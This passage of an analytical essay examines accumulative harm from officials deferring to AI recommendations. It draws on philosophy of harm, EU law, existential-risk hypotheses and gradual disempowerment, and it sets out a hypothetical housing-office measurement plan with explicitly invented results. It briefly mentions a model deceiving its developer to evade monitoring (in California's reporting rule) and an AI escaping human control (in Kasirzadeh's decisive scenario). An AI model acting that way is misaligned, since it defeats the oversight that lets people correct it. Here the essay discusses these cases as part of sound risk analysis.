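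The law can also require reports before anyone is harmed. California requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain "critical safety incidents". These include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if no damage follows. This rule covers a far more dramatic problem than unread files, and it still requires a report only when a specific event occurs.

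The AI Act's rules on monitoring systems after their release are closer to what is needed to detect gradual erosion. They require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, even if no incident has occurred. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the Act does not specify how to analyse the data. A provider could test each year whether officials still catch planted errors, or it could track only crashes and complaints.

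## Accounts of harm without a single harmful event

In the toy model of the housing official, no uneventful case lowered her checking rate by more than 2.4 percentage points. Removing any one of those cases would have left her almost as careless. This makes it hard to say which acceptance did the damage, and could suggest that none did. Philosophers discussed this kind of puzzle long before anyone applied it to software. But they mostly considered people who harm others, whereas the official may be wearing down her own judgement and may not mind.

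### A thousand turns of a switch

In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No victim can feel the difference that one turn makes, but by the end all of them are in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the harmless torturers because each could claim to have harmed nobody.

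Parfit rejects the excuse, arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is too small to notice. He also argues that pain can get slightly worse without the sufferer being able to tell. Similarly, a fall in the official's checking rate from 80% to 77.6% is real even if neither she nor her supervisor could detect it.

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984), a study of what the criminal law may forbid, uses pollution to explain accumulative harm. The exhaust from one car injures nobody, but the exhaust from a million cars may. Driving is useful, so it would make little sense to treat every journey as a wrong. Feinberg proposes that lawmakers decide how much total pollution is tolerable and allocate shares of it, so that someone who exceeds her share does wrong. A housing office could similarly require officials to decide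 one file in ten without a recommendation, which would limit total deference without condemning any single acceptance.

The comparison works less well for the applicants. Every turn of the switch adds to the same victim's pain, whereas each recommendation the official accepts affects a different family. Most of these decisions do no harm. All the harm comes from a few wrong refusals, each of which has a date and a victim even if nobody notices the error. The chance that the official will miss the next error, however, grows gradually.

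Her own loss of judgement does accumulate in one person, but she is also the one making the choices. In 1990, Warren Quinn described a similar case, the puzzle of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that delivers an electric current, with a thousand settings above zero. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. Each step looks worth taking, yet he eventually reaches a setting so painful that he would give back all the money to return to zero. His mistake was to judge each step separately instead of choosing in advance where to stop.

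The official is better off than the self-torturer in one respect, because she can start checking again. But she may feel fine, while he at least knows that he is in pain.

### When the person welcomes the loss

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, a legal analysis of AI's effects on society, follows Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. On that definition, a person who freely agrees to a loss is not harmed by it, because nobody has wronged her. It is doubtful that the official agreed to lose the ability to manage without recommendations, since she accepted them one at a time and nobody asked whether she would give up that ability.

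Whether the official has lost anything of value is also debatable. She has lost little if a good life consists of getting what one wants, because she no longer wants to assess incomes herself. But if being able to judge for oneself is valuable in its own right, she is worse off however content she feels. A practical reason to favor the second view in her case is that she would need to judge for herself again if the office withdrew the system or she moved to a job without one.

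*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, the 2026 paper whose test for rational delegation appeared earlier, uses the term "preference inversion" for a loss of ability that a person welcomes but the paper considers unhealthy. The term applies when she prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. If any condition is missing, her preference counts as rational delegation under the paper's definition. An official meets all three conditions if she prefers the software, insists that she could do without it any time, and then gets half the test files wrong when working without it.

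The theory treats this as the end of a longer process. It predicts that a person's unaided performance holds up for a while as she delegates more, then falls sharply once she passes what the paper calls the surrender threshold. Ordinary skill decay would be more gradual, but group averages could conceal the difference. Suppose that ten officials each get 90% of test files right until they reach their own threshold, then drop to 60%. If one official crosses it each month, the group's average falls by three points a month, which looks like steady decay even though each official's accuracy dropped suddenly. Researchers would have to follow individuals to test the prediction.

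Nobody has done so yet, and the paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. It presents the Polish colonoscopy study as its most direct evidence, but that study did not measure whether endoscopists preferred to work with the software or realised that they had got worse. The paper describes the evidence for lost abilities as "convergent rather than conclusive".

A sceptic could also reply that people have always worried about new tools, as when Plato's Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. The paper argues in response that AI can replace judgement as well as memory and arithmetic, that companies often design AI products to maximise use, and that a personalised system learns about its user while she practises less. These points apply reasonably well to chatbots that remember their users, but poorly to VioGén, which adds up preset weights and produces no commercial gain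 when an officer agrees with it.

Critics could also call the idea of preference inversion paternalistic, because treating someone's preference as a symptom implies that researchers know her interests better than she does. If she protests that she is happy with the arrangement, they could even count that as further evidence of denial.

An official who "discounts" her loss of skill may be underestimating it, which is a factual mistake, or she may know exactly how much she has lost and not care, which is a judgement about her own life. Researchers could tell these apart by asking her to predict her score before an unaided test. If she predicts 55% and gets 55%, she knows what she is giving up, and it would be presumptuous to call her preference inverted. If she predicts 85% and gets 55%, they can show her the result and let her decide what to do about it.

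This fits Feinberg's position in a later book, *Harm to Self* (1986). He accepted interference with a choice that affects only the chooser if the choice is not truly voluntary, for example because it rests on ignorance, but not merely because it is unwise. The charge of paternalism is also weak when other people bear the risk. A housing office that makes officials practise deciding cases without the algorithm is protecting applicants, even if the officials would prefer not to do it.

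### Harm to society at large

Smuha separates three kinds of harm. Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as an applicant whom the office wrongly denies rent support. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, such as all applicants with irregular incomes. Societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares, including people who will never apply for rent support. One such interest is living under officials who can answer for the legality of their decisions.

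One of Smuha's examples resembles the housing office. Public officials may have the final say but not know enough to assess a system's recommendations, and large backlogs can make a thorough review seem like mere delay. She argues that this weakens the rule of law, even for people whose cases never go through the system.

Individual rights offer limited protection against such harm. A refused applicant may not know that software played a part, or may be unable to prove that it changed the result. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem. She also describes a threshold problem, where the loss is too small to justify the cost of a challenge, as €15 a month in rent support might be. Her third problem, egocentrism, is that people consent to a practice because it benefits them, although it may harm others.

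Environmental law faces a similar difficulty, because pollution can damage a shared interest even when nobody can prove a personal injury. Smuha proposes that the EU borrow three of its tools for AI. Organisations would have to assess a system's impact and let the public comment. Independent bodies would gather and publish information about its effects on society. People could obtain information, take part in public decisions and go to court without showing that the system had harmed them personally. The third tool would help most with gradual deference, since hardly any applicant could prove that an official had stopped using her own judgment by the time she decided their case.

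Smuha wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act. *Collective Societal Risks*, by the Swedish government's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, finds that EU rules still concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and leave out the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society.

The comparison with pollution is imperfect because inspectors can check the nitrogen dioxide in a city's air against a legal limit but have no similar instrument for the rule of law. A loose category of societal harm could come to include any change that critics dislike. Smuha's tools can still be useful without an agreed measure, because an impact assessment could require the housing office to state what it will measure and let residents object to omissions.

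### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Researchers who study existential risk from AI have had a similar debate about whether the harm must come from a single event. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause such an outcome. The decisive hypothesis is that a single abrupt event causes it, typically the escape of an extremely capable AI system from human control. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived.

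The accumulative hypothesis assumes that many different AI systems cause local problems, which spread through some connected institutions but not everywhere at once. It also assumes that problems from different sources then make each other worse. As they build up, society becomes less able to correct them, so each new problem is more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a repair.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has destroyed trust in public information, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated many jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Weakened markets collapse, people who distrust every source of information cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

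She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies largely recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves the values of the critical thresholds to later work. Until someone specifies them, it will be hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

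Other writers have adopted the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses it to divide systemic risks and classes enfeeblement as accumulative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a process without a single responsible agent or defining event. Kasirzadeh's version, however, still ends with an event. An incident database would record the cyberattack, though perhaps not the years of weakening that made it so destructive. The housing official's loss of judgement may never lead to such an event.

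### Institutions that no longer depend on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human influence that requires neither a final shock nor an AI system that seeks power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and may stop serving them once they don't. The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
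2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
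6. If all of them drift far enough from what people want, people will no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to meet their basic needs.

Their main evidence that dependence matters comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, other governments might go the same way. This tendency has exceptions. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still taxes and employs its citizens.

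Kulveit and colleagues also note that human officials apply the law with discretion and that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. They concentrate on AI replacing people, but the argument extends to deference. An official who signs every recommendation keeps her job but no longer provides the protection her discretion once gave. People could therefore lose some influence over the state before it dismisses any officials. Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote this paper, also co-wrote the later study of Claude conversations.

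The premise that AI will replace human work and thought is a forecast. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all mental work.

They also answer the objection that institutions can keep each other in check, for instance if the state redistributes the profits from AI. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so the remedy for lost economic power would put their political power at risk. Institutions can also corrupt one another. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes for decades. Many governments eventually restricted smoking anyway, so the example also shows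 that institutions can recover.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario more broadly. He argues that they treat technology as the main force in history and describe only feedback that makes the risks worse. They hardly show people resisting, although workers, voters and social movements have often changed how societies used new technology. For this reason, he considers the scenarios unlikely to unfold as described.

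The criticism is fair but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect those who resist AI to lose out to competitors who adopt it. Neither paper explains when resistance would succeed. Kentucky's judges show on a small scale that people can drift away from recommendations even when the law requires them to consider the advice. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the future safer, though. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could by itself set off serious social conflict.

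It would also be hard to tell whether institutions were drifting as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. Kulveit and colleagues admit that there is often no external reference point for measuring how well a system serves people. They suggest, among other things, tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes. That would require checking how each decision was made, because a count based on signatures would record every file the housing official signs as a human decision.

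### Why gradual harm is easy to miss

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents, and so pay too little attention to harm that depends on a history of use. They call this "trajectory neglect". In one of their examples, a user repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the answers may make other explanations harder for the user to consider.

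Accounts of this kind of harm give three reasons why it is hard to see. First, a slow change in someone's confidence leaves a reviewer nothing conspicuous to inspect, as a dangerous answer would. Second, the harm is hard to attribute to AI, because a person who becomes isolated while using a chatbot may have turned to it because she was already lonely. Third, it is hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a small group that got worse.

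A four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Li, Jiang and Liu discuss, shows why it matters to establish what caused a harm. The researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of interacting with the chatbot and different kinds of conversation, and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so it may not have been the cause.

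Li, Jiang and Liu also warn that changed behaviour is not in itself harm. Advice is often meant to change what people believe or do, and someone who consults a chatbot every day may become more confident or less lonely. Assessors have to specify what would count as a bad outcome and then test whether AI use contributed to it. The position paper does not count how many safety assessments neglect histories of use, so it can't show how common the problem is. Its warning about inference still holds, because a company that finds no unacceptable answer in a sample has learned little about the effects of a year's use.

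### Recording gradual harm in a housing office

These difficulties suggest that a useful record of gradual harm would need to state an adverse outcome, to distinguish harm from other changes. It would also need a baseline of what people could do before they used the system, and repeated measurements to show whether and when that changed. A comparison group would help show whether the system caused the change.

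Suppose the housing office has 60 officials and plans to introduce its recommendation system in January. In December, the office writes down what would count as harm and who would be harmed.

| Who might lose | Adverse outcome | How the office measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | A higher share of wrong decisions than among officials without the system | Auditors re-examine a random sample of decided files |
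| Officials | Unaided accuracy at least 5 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been | Officials decide test files without recommendations |
| Residents in general | Officials can properly explain fewer of their refusals | An independent panel questions officials about a random sample |

The office then randomly chooses 30 officials to receive the system in January, while the other 30 wait a year. All 60 decide 50 test files with known answers in December, in June and again the following December. Nobody sees a recommendation for these files. The invented results are:

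| Correct decisions on test files | Before | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials with the system | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| Officials still waiting | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy fell by 8 points among officials with the system and by 2 points among those without it, so the estimated effect of the system is a loss of 6 points. Without the waiting group, the office would have attributed all 8 points to the system. Without the baseline, it could have compared only the final scores, which differed by 5 points. The June test showed that accuracy was already falling halfway through the year.

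The estimate is still uncertain. Each group made 1,500 decisions per test, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points if every decision is independent. Officials also differ in how they respond to the system, so the true interval would be wider. The office has reasonable evidence that a decline occurred, but not that it reached the 5 points the office had defined as harmful.

The office could find that its officials have lost skill without finding any harm to applicants. If the system is very accurate, audits may show fewer wrong decisions than before. The office would then have to decide whether to pay for more practice in case the system fails. The test files also do not measure deference, because they come without recommendations. To measure it, the office would still need to plant errors in the system's recommendations.

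Testing takes time and can be intrusive. At ten minutes a file, the three tests would take each official 25 hours. Li, Jiang and Liu caution that efforts to detect gradual harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. The office can learn what it needs from test files without recording anyone's screen, and it could have outside researchers keep the individual scores and report only group results to managers. The researchers would need individual scores to look for the sudden drops that the theory of autonomy surrender predicts, but 50 files per test are too few to show them reliably. An official whose true accuracy never changed could easily score 88% on one test and 80% on the next by chance.

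The comparison also ends when the waiting officials get the system. If the harm takes ten years to appear, a one-year delay is too short to reveal it, and few offices would keep half their staff without a useful tool for a decade. The office could instead take a few randomly chosen officials off the system for several months at a time. This would provide a comparison group every year, but the months of unaided work might also restore the skills whose loss the office was trying to measure.
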